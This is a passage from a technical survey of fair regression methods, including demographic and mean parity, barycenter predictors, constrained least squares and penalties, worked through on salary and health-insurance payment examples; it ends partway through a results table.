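This is again a barycenter problem, but with a cost that depends on two numbers per person, $\eta(x)$ and $\Delta(x)$. People with $\Delta(x)=0$ keep their original prediction. Everyone else shares a prediction with a counterpart from the other surplus, and the two meet at

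$$y=\frac{\eta_1/|\Delta_1|+\eta_2/|\Delta_2|}{1/|\Delta_1|+1/|\Delta_2|}.$$

If the features identify the group perfectly, $|\Delta|$ is $1/p_s$, the weights become the group shares, and the ordinary barycenter formula applies. Otherwise there is no explicit formula, because the best way to pair people depends on both $\eta$ and $\Delta$. The solution exists and is unique under a mild condition that excludes large numbers of people with the same $\eta$ and $\Delta$.

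The experience example is simple enough to solve by hand:

| Expected salary | Chance of being in group A | Best unaware fair salary | Barycenter salary (group A / group B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 42 | 36 / – |
| Just under 40 | 100% | 64 | 52 / – |
| Just over 40 | 57% | 43.6 | 52 / 36 |
| Just under 50 | 57% | 56 | 68 / 44 |
| Just over 50 | 0% | 42 | – / 44 |
| 80 | 0% | 64 | – / 68 |

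Both groups have the same distribution of salaries, between 42 and 64. The added squared error is 155.4, compared with 104 for the barycenter and 189.3 for paying everyone 52. But the rule is bizarre, because an applicant just below the line at 40 would lose about 20,000 a year by gaining a little more experience. Only members of group A fall below that line, and the rule pays them more for that reason. The constant salary of 52 is the only rule that satisfies parity here without ever lowering pay as experience rises.

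Divol and Gaucher prove that if the features never determine the group with certainty and $\eta$ violates parity, then no fair unaware predictor can preserve the strict order of $\eta$ within each group. If one did, $\eta$ would be an increasing function of the prediction in each group, and the function would be the same in both because every set of features occurs in both. Since fair predictions have the same distribution in both groups, $\eta$ would too, which contradicts the assumption that it violates parity. A fair unaware predictor can therefore avoid reversals only by giving the same prediction to some people with different values of $\eta$.

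A reversal is not always unjust, because the ranking given by $\eta$ may itself be distorted. In the hobby example, a member of group A with the hobby at rank 0.6 has a market salary of 42, and a member without the hobby at rank 0.5 has one of 40. Without $S$, their predicted salaries are 48.6 and 56, which is the wrong order. The fair salaries of 55.2 and 52 restore the market order.

The result still undermines the legal case for unawareness. The best unaware predictor depends on $\Delta(x)$, an estimate of the missing attribute, and Divol and Gaucher describe this as indirect disparate treatment. The predictor may also raise or lower predictions based on features unrelated to the outcome, only because they help to guess the group. A man with a typically female CV then gains from a correction meant for women, and a woman with a typically male one loses.

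### Correcting an existing model without seeing the group

*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) turns this into an algorithm that handles any number of groups. The algorithm needs an estimate of $\eta(x)$, a classifier that estimates $\mathbb{P}(S=s\mid X=x)$, the group shares, and the features of a set of unlabelled people. The aware correction needs each unlabelled person's group as well as their features.

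The method restricts predictions to a grid of values and lets them be random, so a person with features $x$ receives the value $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. Parity then says that each value must be equally common in every group, which is a linear condition on these probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(y\mid X)\,t_s(X)\big]=0,\qquad t_s(x)=1-\frac{\mathbb{P}(S=s\mid X=x)}{p_s}.$$

The condition involves only $X$, so the algorithm can check it without knowing anyone's group. The best probabilities, after a small adjustment that smooths the problem, are

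$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\Big\{\beta\Big[\sum_s w_s(y)\,t_s(x)-(\eta(x)-y)^2\Big]\Big\}.$$

Each value $y$ has a bonus or penalty $w_s(y)$ for each group $s$. These terms affect predictions more for people whose features better predict their group. With two groups, they sum to a multiple of $\Delta(x)$. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the probability on the best value but makes $w_s(y)$ harder to compute.

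All bonuses start at zero, so the first predictions are accurate but unfair. The algorithm draws one person at a time, adjusts the bonuses slightly, and discards the person's data. Over time, unfairness falls and error rises. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, after $T$ people, both the violation beyond a chosen tolerance and the extra squared error are of order $1/\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the group shares and the size of the bonuses. In practice, they found that going through the same people several times helped.

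One weakness of this method is that parity depends on the classifier that estimates the group probability, whereas the aware correction comes close to parity with any base model. An error in the estimated probability is divided by the group's share of the population before it adds to the violation, so for a group that makes up 5% of the population, an error of 0.02 adds 0.4. Another weakness is that the tolerance applies to each grid value separately, so small differences can add up, and a finer grid needs a much smaller tolerance. If the grid for the salaries has steps of 0.5, the probability of each value in either group exceeds its probability in the whole population by at most 0.015. A tolerance of 0.015 would therefore accept the uncorrected salaries, whose KS distance is 0.75.

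### Reducing the problem to classification

The reduction of Agarwal and colleagues trains the model under the constraint instead of correcting it afterwards. The user chooses a class of models, such as linear models or tree ensembles, and the algorithm searches that class for the best fair predictor. Training requires $S$, but the finished predictor uses $S$ only if the user includes it among the features. The method works for squared error and many other losses, and a simpler variant enforces bounded group loss.

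The algorithm turns regression into a series of yes/no classifications, each with its own effect on the squared error. It divides the range of predictions into a grid and decides at each grid point $z$ whether a person's predicted salary should be at least $z$. With steps of 10, predictions between 40 and 50 count as 45, those between 50 and 60 as 55, and so on. For a person who actually earns 45, a yes at 40 raises the prediction from 35 to 45 and reduces the squared error by 100. Another yes at 50 increases the error by 100, and a yes at 60 increases it by 300 more. Adding up these changes gives the squared error of the final prediction, apart from a constant. A single model $f$ determines every answer by whether $f(x)\ge z$, so the answer can't be yes at 60 and no at 50.

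Parity now means that at every grid point, each group has the same share of yes answers as the whole population, up to a tolerance. The algorithm attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each group and grid point. Suppose that too few members of group A reach 60, and the multiplier for this shortfall is 100. The cost of a yes at 60 then falls by 150 for every member of group A and rises by 100 for every member of group B. The reduction for group A is $100/0.4-100$, where 0.4 is the group's share of the population, and the 100 is subtracted because a yes in group A also raises the population's share of yes answers. $S$ enters the training only through these adjusted costs.

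The algorithm solves the problem as a repeated game. In each round, a standard classification method finds the model with the lowest sum of loss and weighted constraint violations. The algorithm then increases the weights on the constraints that this model violates. It stops when neither a different model nor different weights would improve on the average of the rounds so far by more than a small amount.

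The resulting average is a randomised predictor that picks one of the models from the rounds at random and uses its prediction. Randomising widens the choice of predictors and can improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but two identical applicants may receive different salaries. An employer could avoid this by drawing one model and using it for everybody, but parity holds for the mixture, and a single model drawn from it may be far from fair.

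For model classes of ordinary complexity and $n$ training examples, Agarwal and colleagues prove that with high probability the loss exceeds that of the best fair mixture by at most order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. The violation in a group with $n_s$ members exceeds the tolerance by at most order $1/\sqrt{n_s}$, up to the same factors. Unlike the theorem of Divol and Gaucher, their theorem covers any finite number of groups, but it compares the learned predictor only with predictors from the chosen class.

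The computation is slow. Each person appears once for every grid point, and the theory requires about $\sqrt n$ grid points, so 10,000 people become a million training examples in every round. The bound on the number of rounds grows like $n^2$, although the algorithm can stop much earlier. Agarwal and colleagues used 40 grid points in their experiments and still ran this version only on data sets of about 2,000 people. When Chzhen and colleagues ran the published code for comparison, it took 13.5 hours on a laptop processor.

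A faster version finds the prediction with the lowest adjusted cost for each person, then fits an ordinary least-squares regression to these new targets. It needs only $n$ examples per round, but it is a heuristic and the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee rarely covers the slow version either, because it requires the classification method to find the true minimum of the cost in every round. Agarwal and colleagues themselves minimised a more tractable substitute.

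### How much error parity forces on the groups

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, asks what no algorithm can avoid. Let $\varepsilon_s=\big(\mathbb{E}[|Y-f|^p\mid S=s]\big)^{1/p}$ be the error in group $s$, which is the mean absolute error for $p=1$ and the root-mean-square error for $p=2$. Every predictor that satisfies demographic parity has

$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\ \ge\ W_p(Y_A,Y_B),$$

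where $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ stand for the distributions of actual outcomes in the two groups. The proof uses the triangle inequality, as the one for partial parity did. The walk from group A's outcomes to the shared distribution of predictions is at most $\varepsilon_A$ long, the walk from there to group B's outcomes is at most $\varepsilon_B$, and together they can't be shorter than the direct route.

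If everyone earns exactly their expected salary, the two groups' errors must add up to at least 20 for $p=1$ and 20.8 for $p=2$. Zhao states the bound for unaware predictors, but the proof also holds for predictors that use the sensitive attribute. The barycenter salaries attain the $p=2$ bound, with errors of 12.5 in group A and 8.3 in group B.

For squared error, the bound is tight when the shared distribution lies on the shortest path in Wasserstein distance between the groups' outcome distributions and the predictions rank the members of each group in the order of their actual outcomes. An unaware predictor can meet both conditions only if the features reveal a person's rank within their group without revealing the group or requiring knowledge of it. The hobby example meets this requirement, as does an example of Zhao's in which the features have the same normal distribution in both groups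 but one group's outcomes are higher by 2. In Zhao's example, the best rule predicts the midpoint between the two groups' outcomes and is off by 1 in each group. The bound is not tight in the experience example, where the best unaware predictor has errors of 14.3 and 11.1, totaling 25.4.

Noise also weakens the bound. Zhao's version for noisy outcomes gives a lower bound on the increase in the groups' errors, but it subtracts twice the unavoidable error in each group. If the market salaries had noise of just over 5 in each group, that bound would be negative and therefore uninformative. For squared error, we can avoid this by applying the same argument to the expected salaries $f^*$ instead of the actual ones. The root-mean-square changes in the two groups' predictions must then add up to at least 20.8, whatever the noise.

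Zhao warns that the error over the whole population can hide which group bears most of it. If group A had been only 5% of the population, the barycenter would have changed its salaries by 19.8 and group B's by 1.0, but the overall error would have been only 4.5. Zhao recommends judging predictors by the plain average of the two groups' errors. For root-mean-square error, though, this average is the same for every shared distribution on the direct route between the groups' distributions, including the one that leaves group B unchanged and moves group A all the way to it. The average therefore reflects a large change to the minority's salaries, but minimizing it doesn't favor a smaller one.

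Parity can increase an unaware predictor's error more than an aware predictor's, contrary to a further claim in the paper. In the experience example, both start from the same perfect predictions, and parity adds 155.4 to the squared error without $S$ and 104 with it. Zhao argues that the increase is smaller for the unaware predictor because the aware one starts with lower error and both then choose from the same set of fair predictors. But the sets differ, since an aware predictor may also use fair rules that depend on $S$, and the proof compares only a lower bound on the unaware predictor's increase with the exact increase for the aware one. The claim does hold in the hobby example, where parity adds 26 without $S$ and 104 with it.

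## Equalising average predictions while fitting

An employer who finds full demographic parity too demanding, and only wants to stop one group from earning less on average, can use mean parity, which requires equal average predictions across groups. Mean parity is also easier to impose during fitting, because a linear model's average predictions depend linearly on its coefficients. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), who began this line of work, applied such constraints to discrimination in crime prediction and to removing differences between batches of data, which is mathematically the same problem.

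### One constraint and one multiplier

Let the rows of the matrix $X$ hold people's features, and let $y$ hold their outcomes and $w$ the model's coefficients. Write $c$ for the average features of group A minus those of group B. The gap in average predictions is then $c^\top w$, and the problem is

$$\min_w\ \|y-Xw\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^\top w=0.$$

To solve it, add the term $2\lambda c^\top w$ to the squared error, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative to zero. If $\hat w$ denotes the ordinary least-squares coefficients, this gives $w=\hat w-\lambda(X^\top X)^{-1}c$. The constraint then determines $\lambda$:

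$$w=\hat w-\frac{c^\top\hat w}{c^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}c}\,(X^\top X)^{-1}c.$$

The numerator is the gap that ordinary least squares leaves. If it is zero, the coefficients don't change. Otherwise they move in the direction that closes the gap with the smallest total squared change in the predictions.

When $S$ is an input, the correction adds the same constant to every prediction within a group. In the salary example, it again raises predictions by 12 for group A and lowers them by 8 for group B, which adds 96 to the squared error. With 400 people sampled from group A and 600 from group B, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.55 thousand, so mean parity also needs less data than full parity.

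When $S$ is not an input, the result depends on which other features the model has. In the experience example, a model that is linear in experience can equalise the averages only by setting the slope to zero, so it predicts 52 for everyone and the squared error rises by 189.3. Full parity raises the squared error of the best unaware predictor, which need not be linear, by only 155.4.

The added error falls to 166.5 when the model can also use the irrelevant hobby from before, which 70% of group A and 20% of group B have regardless of their experience. The model adds 9,800 to the predicted annual pay of anyone with the hobby and cuts the amount it adds for experience by three quarters. An unaware model therefore uses proxies for group membership under mean parity, just as it does under full parity.

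*Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the closed form to kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of a person's similarities to the people in the training data. The model can fit curves but is linear in its weights, so mean parity is still a linear constraint. The method handles several groups, with one constraint for each group after the first.

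They also allow partial parity, in which every group keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of its original distance from the overall average. The best predictor is a mix that gives weight $\alpha$ to the unconstrained predictor and $1-\alpha$ to the one with equal means. The added error is $(1-\alpha)^2$ times that of exact mean parity, so halving the gap in average salaries adds 24 to the error, while closing it adds 96. Chzhen and Schreuder's mix has $\sqrt\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$ only because they measure unfairness in squared units.

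### Exempting differences with a permitted explanation

Equal averages can be the wrong goal when the groups differ in something that ought to affect pay. Komiyama and Shimao (2017), in *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning*, give the example of the Adult census data, in which women work fewer hours a week than men on average. Equalising the average incomes of men and women would mean lower hourly pay for men, which they call reverse discrimination.

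Calders and colleagues deal with this by using propensity scores, which summarise several variables in a single number. A person's propensity score is the probability that they belong to group A given a chosen set of permitted explanatory variables, such as working hours and occupation. Among people with the same score, these variables have the same distribution in both groups, so they cannot explain any remaining difference in average pay.

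*Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators* (Ogura and Takeda, 2020) describes the procedure. The analyst estimates the scores, usually by logistic regression, and sorts people into five strata by score. Within each stratum, the model's average predictions must then be equal across groups. This replaces the single constraint with five, each with its own multiplier, and the solution still has a closed form.

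Suppose that the lowest-paid three quarters of group A and the lowest-paid quarter of group B work part-time, and that working time is the only permitted variable. There are then two strata:

| Average predicted salary | Group A | Group B | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 37.5 | 45 | 40 in both groups |
| Full-time | 47.5 | 65 | 61.8 in both groups |
| Everyone | 40 | 60 | 45.5 in A, 56.4 in B |

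If the model can adjust each group separately within each stratum, the squared error rises by 30.7, about a third of the increase from equalising the overall averages. The remaining gap of 10.9 comes entirely from working time. Whether this gap is acceptable depends on why group A works part-time. If employers refuse its members full-time contracts, exempting working time preserves an effect of discrimination. The method cannot determine whether the exemption is justified, because it takes the list of permitted variables as an input.

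The number of strata is also hard to choose. With too few, people in the same stratum still differ in the permitted variables, and the constraint removes differences it should have kept. Ogura and Takeda identify three situations in which an analyst cannot simply add strata:

- One group is much larger, so some strata contain nobody from the other. In their simulated data with an 80:20 split, more than three strata were impossible.
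- The model has few features. Each constraint removes one degree of freedom, and with seven features, seven strata forced every coefficient to zero.
- The permitted variables almost identify the group, so most people's scores are close to 0 or 1 and few strata contain both groups.

They propose replacing the strata with weights. Each member of group A gets the weight $1/e$, where $e$ is their propensity score, and each member of group B gets $1/(1-e)$. The weighted average predictions of the two groups must then be equal. This takes only one constraint, but differences in opposite directions can cancel. In the example above, the best fit under this constraint predicts pay 2.7 higher for group A's part-timers than for group B's, and 2.2 lower for its full-timers.

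A second version also uses a model of the outcomes and estimates the unexplained gap correctly if either that model or the propensity model is right. In the simulation with unequal groups, the squared error in estimating this gap was 10.3 with strata, 6.8 with weights and 6.5 with the second version. When the permitted variables nearly identified the group, the errors were 14.9, 21.4 and 1.6. Weighting alone was worse than stratifying in that case because it relies entirely on the estimated propensity scores.

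### What equal averages leave undone

Of the 104 that full parity adds to the squared error of the salaries, equalising the averages accounts for 96 and equalising the spreads for the other 8. Tierny and colleagues have names for the two parts. They split unfairness, the weighted squared $W_2$ distance to the barycenter, into

$$U(f)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid S]\big)}_{\text{first-moment disparity}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f\mid S)}\big)}_{\text{second-moment disparity}}.$$

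Mean parity removes the first term, the variance of the group means, and leaves the second, the variance of the groups' standard deviations, untouched.

The formula is exact when the groups' distributions have the same shape, as they do for the salaries. Otherwise, it needs a third term for differences in shape. For two groups, this term is $2p_Ap_B\sigma_A\sigma_B(1-r)$, where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations and $r$ is the correlation between the two quantile functions.

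The shifted salaries still have a KS distance of 0.25, even though the remaining 8 seems negligible. Group B contains both the best-paid 15% and the worst-paid 15% of all employees.

Other distributions can be much further apart. If everyone in group A has a predicted salary of 51, while 99% of group B have 50 and the other 1% have 150, the averages are equal but the KS distance is 0.99. In the other direction, Wei and colleagues prove that the total distance of the group means from the overall mean never exceeds the corresponding total of Wasserstein-1 distances. For 0/1 predictions, equal averages do guarantee demographic parity, because the average is the share of 1s, which determines the whole distribution.

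Zhao and Chen (2020), in *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning For Fair Regression*, object that methods like that of Calders and colleagues remove correlation without removing dependence. They instead constrain the Mann–Whitney $U$, a rank statistic that reflects how often a random member of one group has a higher prediction than a random member of the other. They require this to happen about half the time. With the original salaries, a random member of group A has the higher salary only one time in 16. But the shifted salaries already satisfy the requirement, because both groups are symmetric around 52. The rank constraint therefore doesn't guarantee independence either, and it makes the optimisation non-convex.

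There is also an argument for equalising only the averages. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) considers a system that recommends jobs. Groups may differ in how much they value flexible hours, remote work or a short commute, and making the recommendations fully independent of the group could make them less useful to everyone. Requiring the recommended jobs to have the same average salary for each group would still prevent the system from steering one group towards worse-paid jobs overall. This argument is weaker where a cutoff decides who gets something, because fairness then depends on the share of each group above the cutoff.

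### Limiting the share of variance that the attribute explains

Calders and colleagues compare two groups, but an employer may want to control for a numeric attribute such as age, or for age, race and sex together. In 2018, Komiyama and colleagues proposed a method for this that caps the share of the predictions' variance that the sensitive attributes explain.

The method starts with a step that Komiyama and Shimao had used a year earlier. It regresses every feature on the sensitive attributes and keeps only the residuals $U$, the part of the features that is uncorrelated with $S$. (To exempt a permitted variable, Komiyama and Shimao leave it out of this step.) The model, with all variables centred, is then $\hat y=Sa+Ub$. Because $S$ and $U$ are uncorrelated, the variance of the predictions splits into two parts, and the constraint is

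$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Sa)}{\mathrm{Var}(Sa)+\mathrm{Var}(Ub)}\le r.$$

For the original salaries, the share is 51%, the squared correlation computed earlier. With $r=0$, the coefficients on $S$ must be zero, and the model predicts from the residuals alone. In the experience example, this again raises group A by 12 and lowers group B by 8. Two people who start at 50 then receive 62 and 42, because each person's experience counts only relative to their group's average. The method therefore needs $S$ at prediction time even when the coefficients on $S$ are zero.

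If a constraint caps the share of variance that $S$ explains, a model can also satisfy it by increasing the variance that $S$ does not explain. For example, if the employer sets $r=0.2$, the most accurate solution reduces the gap between the group averages from 20 to 11.9 but increases all differences within each group by 21%, adding 19.7 to the squared error. The constraint is also non-convex as written. Komiyama and colleagues can convert the problem into a convex one, but Petrulionyte and colleagues note that the published code depends on specialised solvers.

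A ridge penalty on the coefficients of $S$ achieves the same control more simply:

$$\min_{a,b}\ \|y-Sa-Ub\|^2+\lambda\|a\|^2.$$

Since $S$ and $U$ are uncorrelated, the coefficients $b$ keep their ordinary least-squares values whatever $\lambda$ is, while $a=(S^\top S+\lambda I)^{-1}S^\top y$ shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ grows. The analyst only has to search for the one value of $\lambda$ at which the share equals $r$. For the salaries with $r=0.2$, the gap falls to 9.9 and differences within groups do not change. The added error is 24.7, five more than with the direct cap, but the effect of the correction is much easier to explain to employees.

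Both methods remove only linear association, so the coding of $S$ matters. Suppose three equally large age bands, coded 1, 2 and 3, have average predictions of 50, 56 and 50. The predictions have zero correlation with the age code, but the averages differ. Using a separate 0/1 variable for each band avoids this. Wei and colleagues prove that, under a sufficiently rich coding of this kind, zero covariance is equivalent to mean parity, provided the model is built from the same coding.

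### Penalties on pairs of people and on dependence

Instead of imposing a constraint, one can add a penalty to the loss and let its weight determine how much disparity remains. Berk and colleagues compare every member of group A with every member of group B and give more weight to pairs with similar outcomes. Let $d(y_i,y_j)\geq0$ be that weight and $f_i-f_j$ the difference in predictions for the pair. Their individual and group penalties are

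$$\frac{1}{n_An_B}\sum_{i\in A,\,j\in B}d(y_i,y_j)\,(f_i-f_j)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\Big(\frac{1}{n_An_B}\sum_{i\in A,\,j\in B}d(y_i,y_j)\,(f_i-f_j)\Big)^2.$$

The individual penalty squares each difference before adding, so every pair with unequal predictions adds to the penalty. The group penalty adds the differences before squaring, so a pair that favours group A can offset one that favours group B. Both are convex for linear models. A hybrid penalty sorts the pairs into classes, for example by whether both people repaid a loan or both defaulted, and lets them offset each other only within a class.

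If all pairs have the same weight, the group penalty is a multiple of the squared gap in means, so it is zero when the groups' average predictions are equal, as Calders and colleagues require. The individual penalty then equals the squared gap plus the two groups' variances, so only a constant prediction brings it to zero. For the salaries, it falls from 566.7 to 166.7 after the shift to equal means.

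For continuous outcomes, Berk and colleagues use the weight $e^{-(y_i-y_j)^2}$ on standardised outcomes, which nearly ignores pairs with very different outcomes. If the weight counted only pairs with exactly equal outcomes, the original salaries would not be penalised, despite a KS distance of 0.75, because two people who earn 50 both have a prediction of 50. The barycenter salaries would be penalised because they give those two people 68 and 44. These penalties therefore suit an employer who trusts the recorded outcomes and wants similar people treated alike, but they do little about bias in those outcomes.

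Pérez-Suay and colleagues proposed a penalty based on a general measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This adds up squared covariances between functions of the predictions and functions of the sensitive attributes. With sufficiently rich sets of functions on both sides, it is zero only if the two are independent. The simplest version uses linear functions on both sides, and Petrulionyte and colleagues give its closed form:

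$$w=\Big(X^\top X+\rho I+\frac{\lambda}{n^2}\,X^\top HSS^\top HX\Big)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

Here $\rho$ is the ridge weight, $\lambda$ is the fairness weight, and the matrix $H$ subtracts the average from each column. The last term in the brackets penalises the squared covariance between the predictions and each column of $S$. With two groups, this term is again the squared gap in means, up to a constant.

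The nonlinear version of Pérez-Suay and colleagues' method uses rich functions of $S$ but only linear functions of the predictions. It can detect, for example, that predictions are highest in middle age. But if the average prediction is the same at every value of $S$, its covariance with any function of $S$ is zero, so this version cannot detect a difference in spread. To penalise the spread that mean parity leaves in the salaries, the method would also need nonlinear functions of the predictions, such as their squares. Rich functions also require a lot of computation, because the method compares every person with every other. With 66,666 training examples, the table of comparisons has about 4.4 billion entries.

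### Continuous attributes and neural networks

Petrulionyte and colleagues penalise differences in the averages directly. Their objective is

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y)^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid S]\big),$$

in which the second term is the first-moment disparity of Tierny and colleagues, now for attributes of any kind. With two groups, one can compute it from two averages. With continuous attributes, hardly any two people share the same value of $S$. In Communities and Crime, for instance, they describe each community by ten percentages covering race, age, immigration and language, so there are no groups to average over.

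They therefore estimate the conditional average by a second regression inside the first. The function $h(s)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid S=s]$ is the best prediction of $f(X)$ from $S$, so a neural network can learn it by minimising $\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-h(S))^2]$. Each time the predictor changes, $h$ changes too, which seems to require tracking how one network responds to the other. For squared error this turns out to be unnecessary. Write $\nabla$ for the derivative with respect to the predictor's parameters and $\bar f$ for the overall average prediction. The gradient is

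$$\nabla F=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y)\,\nabla f(X)\big]+2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h(S)-\bar f)\,\nabla f(X)\big].$$

The derivative of the variance is $2\,\mathbb{E}[(h-\bar f)\nabla h]$; the change in $\bar f$ drops out because $h-\bar f$ averages zero. Since $\nabla h$ is the average of $\nabla f$ among people with the same $S$, we can replace it with $\nabla f$ without changing the expectation. For the salaries, $h-\bar f$ is −12 in group A and +8 in group B. A step against the gradient raises predictions in A and lowers them in B, in the proportions that the Lagrange multiplier gave. With $\lambda=1$, an aware predictor ends up with half the original gap.

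Training alternates between the two networks, updating $h$ for several steps on one half of the training data and then the predictor for one step. The predictor's update uses the outcomes in the other half for accuracy and plugs the current $h$ into the fairness term. A second variant instead differentiates through a few training steps of $h$, which takes more time and memory.

Jiang and colleagues had earlier estimated the conditional average by kernel smoothing, which averages the predictions for people with nearby values of $S$. Their code does this at every point of a grid with 18 values per attribute. The grid has 324 points for two attributes, but $18^{10}$, about 3.6 trillion, for ten. Petrulionyte and colleagues calculate that storing the coordinates for a single batch of 200 examples would take 28.6 petabytes. Even with a coarser grid, there would be few people to average over at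 each point, because people who are similar in all ten attributes are rare. Splitting each of the ten percentages into "low" and "high" gives 1,024 combinations, so the 1,994 communities average about two per combination. A regression can do better by learning patterns that hold across many combinations, such as the average prediction rising steadily with one percentage.

To test whether the method targets only the averages, Petrulionyte and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on two features. The average of the first feature follows a wavy curve in $S$ with no linear trend. The second always averages zero, but its spread varies with $S$. A linear predictor can reach mean parity by dropping the first feature, which adds about 1 to the squared error. Full independence requires dropping both and adds about 6. The method with the explicit gradient followed the best possible trade-off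 over almost the whole range and kept the second feature. Penalties based on linear association, including the linear HSIC penalty, could not detect how the first feature's average varies with $S$.

The inner regression is also the method's main weakness. If $h$ is too rigid, it misses real disparities, and training does not remove them. An overly flexible $h$ fits chance variation as if it were disparity, so the predictor loses accuracy without becoming fairer. When evaluating a predictor, Petrulionyte and colleagues reduce this risk of overfitting by fitting $h$ on one part of the held-out data and measuring the variance on another. They acknowledge that the conditional average can still be hard to estimate when there are many sensitive attributes.

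## Equalising average errors with mean-residual constraints

Mean parity would be harmful in health insurance. Several countries bar insurers from charging sick people higher premiums and instead pay insurers more for members with higher predicted spending. If people with and without schizophrenia had the same average prediction, insurers would lose money on members with schizophrenia and have an incentive to avoid them, the same incentive that Zink and Rose describe.

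Insurers in these markets usually have to accept every applicant, but a poor network of doctors for a disease deters patients who have it, as van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues (2016) point out in *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression*. *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* describes the opposite case, in which insurers would advertise that they have contracted the best specialists for each chronic disease, but reports no such advertisement in any country with this kind of market.

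### Equal predictions and equal errors conflict

In each group, the average outcome is the average prediction plus the average residual. Subtracting group B's version of this from group A's gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid B]=\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid A]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid B]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y-f\mid A]-\mathbb{E}[Y-f\mid B]\big).$$

If both brackets on the right are zero, the left side is zero too. A predictor can therefore have equal average predictions and equal average residuals across groups only if the groups have equal average outcomes. Similar impossibility results hold for classifiers.

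For the salaries, the left side is −20. With the regression function, the first bracket is −20 and the second is 0. The barycenter predictor averages 52 in both groups, which leaves mean residuals of −12 in group A and +8 in group B, so the first bracket is 0 and the second is −20. With a predictor halfway between these two, each bracket is −10.

A least-squares regression with an intercept and a 0/1 input for the group meets the residual requirement automatically. Its residuals are uncorrelated with every input, so they average zero in both groups. A constraint is only useful when the formula has to leave the group out. Van Kleef and colleagues give two examples from the 2015 Dutch formula, which underpaid insurers by about 1,231 euros a year for each person who had used home care in the previous year, and by 922 euros for each person who had used physiotherapy. The Dutch health minister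 nevertheless considered past use unsuitable as an input, because insurers would then earn more by providing more of these services.

That worry is realistic. Van Kleef, van Vliet and Vanhommerig (2026), in *WPR-analyse risicoverevening 2026*, simulated savings by a single insurer under the Dutch formula, which now uses past spending on medical devices. They found that an insurer that permanently spends less on devices can end up worse off, because the payments it receives in future fall by more than it saves.

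When a predictor doesn't take the group as an input, its average errors can differ a lot between groups. In the hobby example, the best predictor based on the test score and the irrelevant hobby predicts 49 on average for group A and 54 for group B. The actual averages are 40 and 60, so the mean residuals are −9 and +6, a difference of −15.

### What a constraint does to the predictions

Let $D_0$ be the mean residual difference that ordinary least squares leaves, and let $c$ again be the average features of group A minus those of group B. Changing the coefficients from $\hat w$ to $w$ changes the difference to $D_0-c^\top(w-\hat w)$. The smallest correction that brings it to zero is

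$$w=\hat w+\frac{D_0}{k}\,(X^\top X)^{-1}c,\qquad k=c^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}c.$$

This is the mean-parity solution with a different target. If the formula underpredicts for group A, the correction raises predictions for people with features typical of group A and lowers them for people with features typical of group B.

How much accuracy this costs depends on how well the features identify the group. For a model with an intercept, the increase in mean squared error works out as

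$$\frac{p(1-p)\,D_0^2}{\rho^2},$$

where $p$ is group A's share of the population and $\rho^2$ is the share of the variance in group membership that a linear regression on the features explains.

In the hobby example, $\rho^2$ is only 0.25, and the increase is $0.24\times 225/0.25=216$. At the median test score, the predicted salary falls from 46 to 28 for people with the hobby and rises from 56 to 68 for people without it. The group averages are now correct, at 40 and 60. But the predictions are less accurate overall than predicting 52 for everyone, and a member of group B who has the hobby and a market salary of 60 gets a prediction of 28.

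### Five estimators

Zink and Rose compared five ways to reduce the underpayment of one group:

- **Average constraint.** The group's average prediction must equal its average observed spending. This comes from van Kleef and colleagues. On its own it can raise total payments, so a payer with a fixed budget also has to constrain the total.
- **Weighted average constraint.** This also comes from van Kleef and colleagues, and leaves a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the underpayment under ordinary least squares.
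- **Covariance constraint.** Zink and Rose adapted this from work on classification. It limits the covariance between group membership and the residual.
- **Mean residual difference penalty.** Following Calders and colleagues, this adds $\lambda D^2$ to the sum of squared errors, where $D$ is the mean residual difference.
- **Net compensation penalty.** This was new with Zink and Rose. It adds $\lambda$ times the group's average residual, without squaring it.

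The covariance constraint is the mean-residual requirement in other units. Code $S$ as 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and write $\bar r_A$ and $\bar r_B$ for the mean residuals. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,\,Y-f)=p\,\bar r_A-p\big(p\,\bar r_A+(1-p)\,\bar r_B\big)=p(1-p)(\bar r_A-\bar r_B).$$

Once we know the size of the group, the covariance therefore tells us nothing that the mean residual difference does not.

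### Paying for mental health care

Zink and Rose tested these methods on 100,000 people from MarketScan, a database of US private insurance claims that the government had used to develop an earlier payment formula. They predicted each person's spending in 2016 from age, sex and 62 groups of diagnoses recorded in 2015. The 13.8% of the sample with a mental health or substance use disorder had average annual spending of $11,520, compared with $5,880 for everyone else.

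The table gives the best version of each method, measured by cross-validation. Amounts are in dollars per person per year. A positive residual difference means that the formula underpredicts for the group with these disorders.

| Method | $R^2$ | Net compensation, people with disorders | Net compensation, everyone else | Mean residual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 12.9% | −1,872 | +293 | 2,165 |
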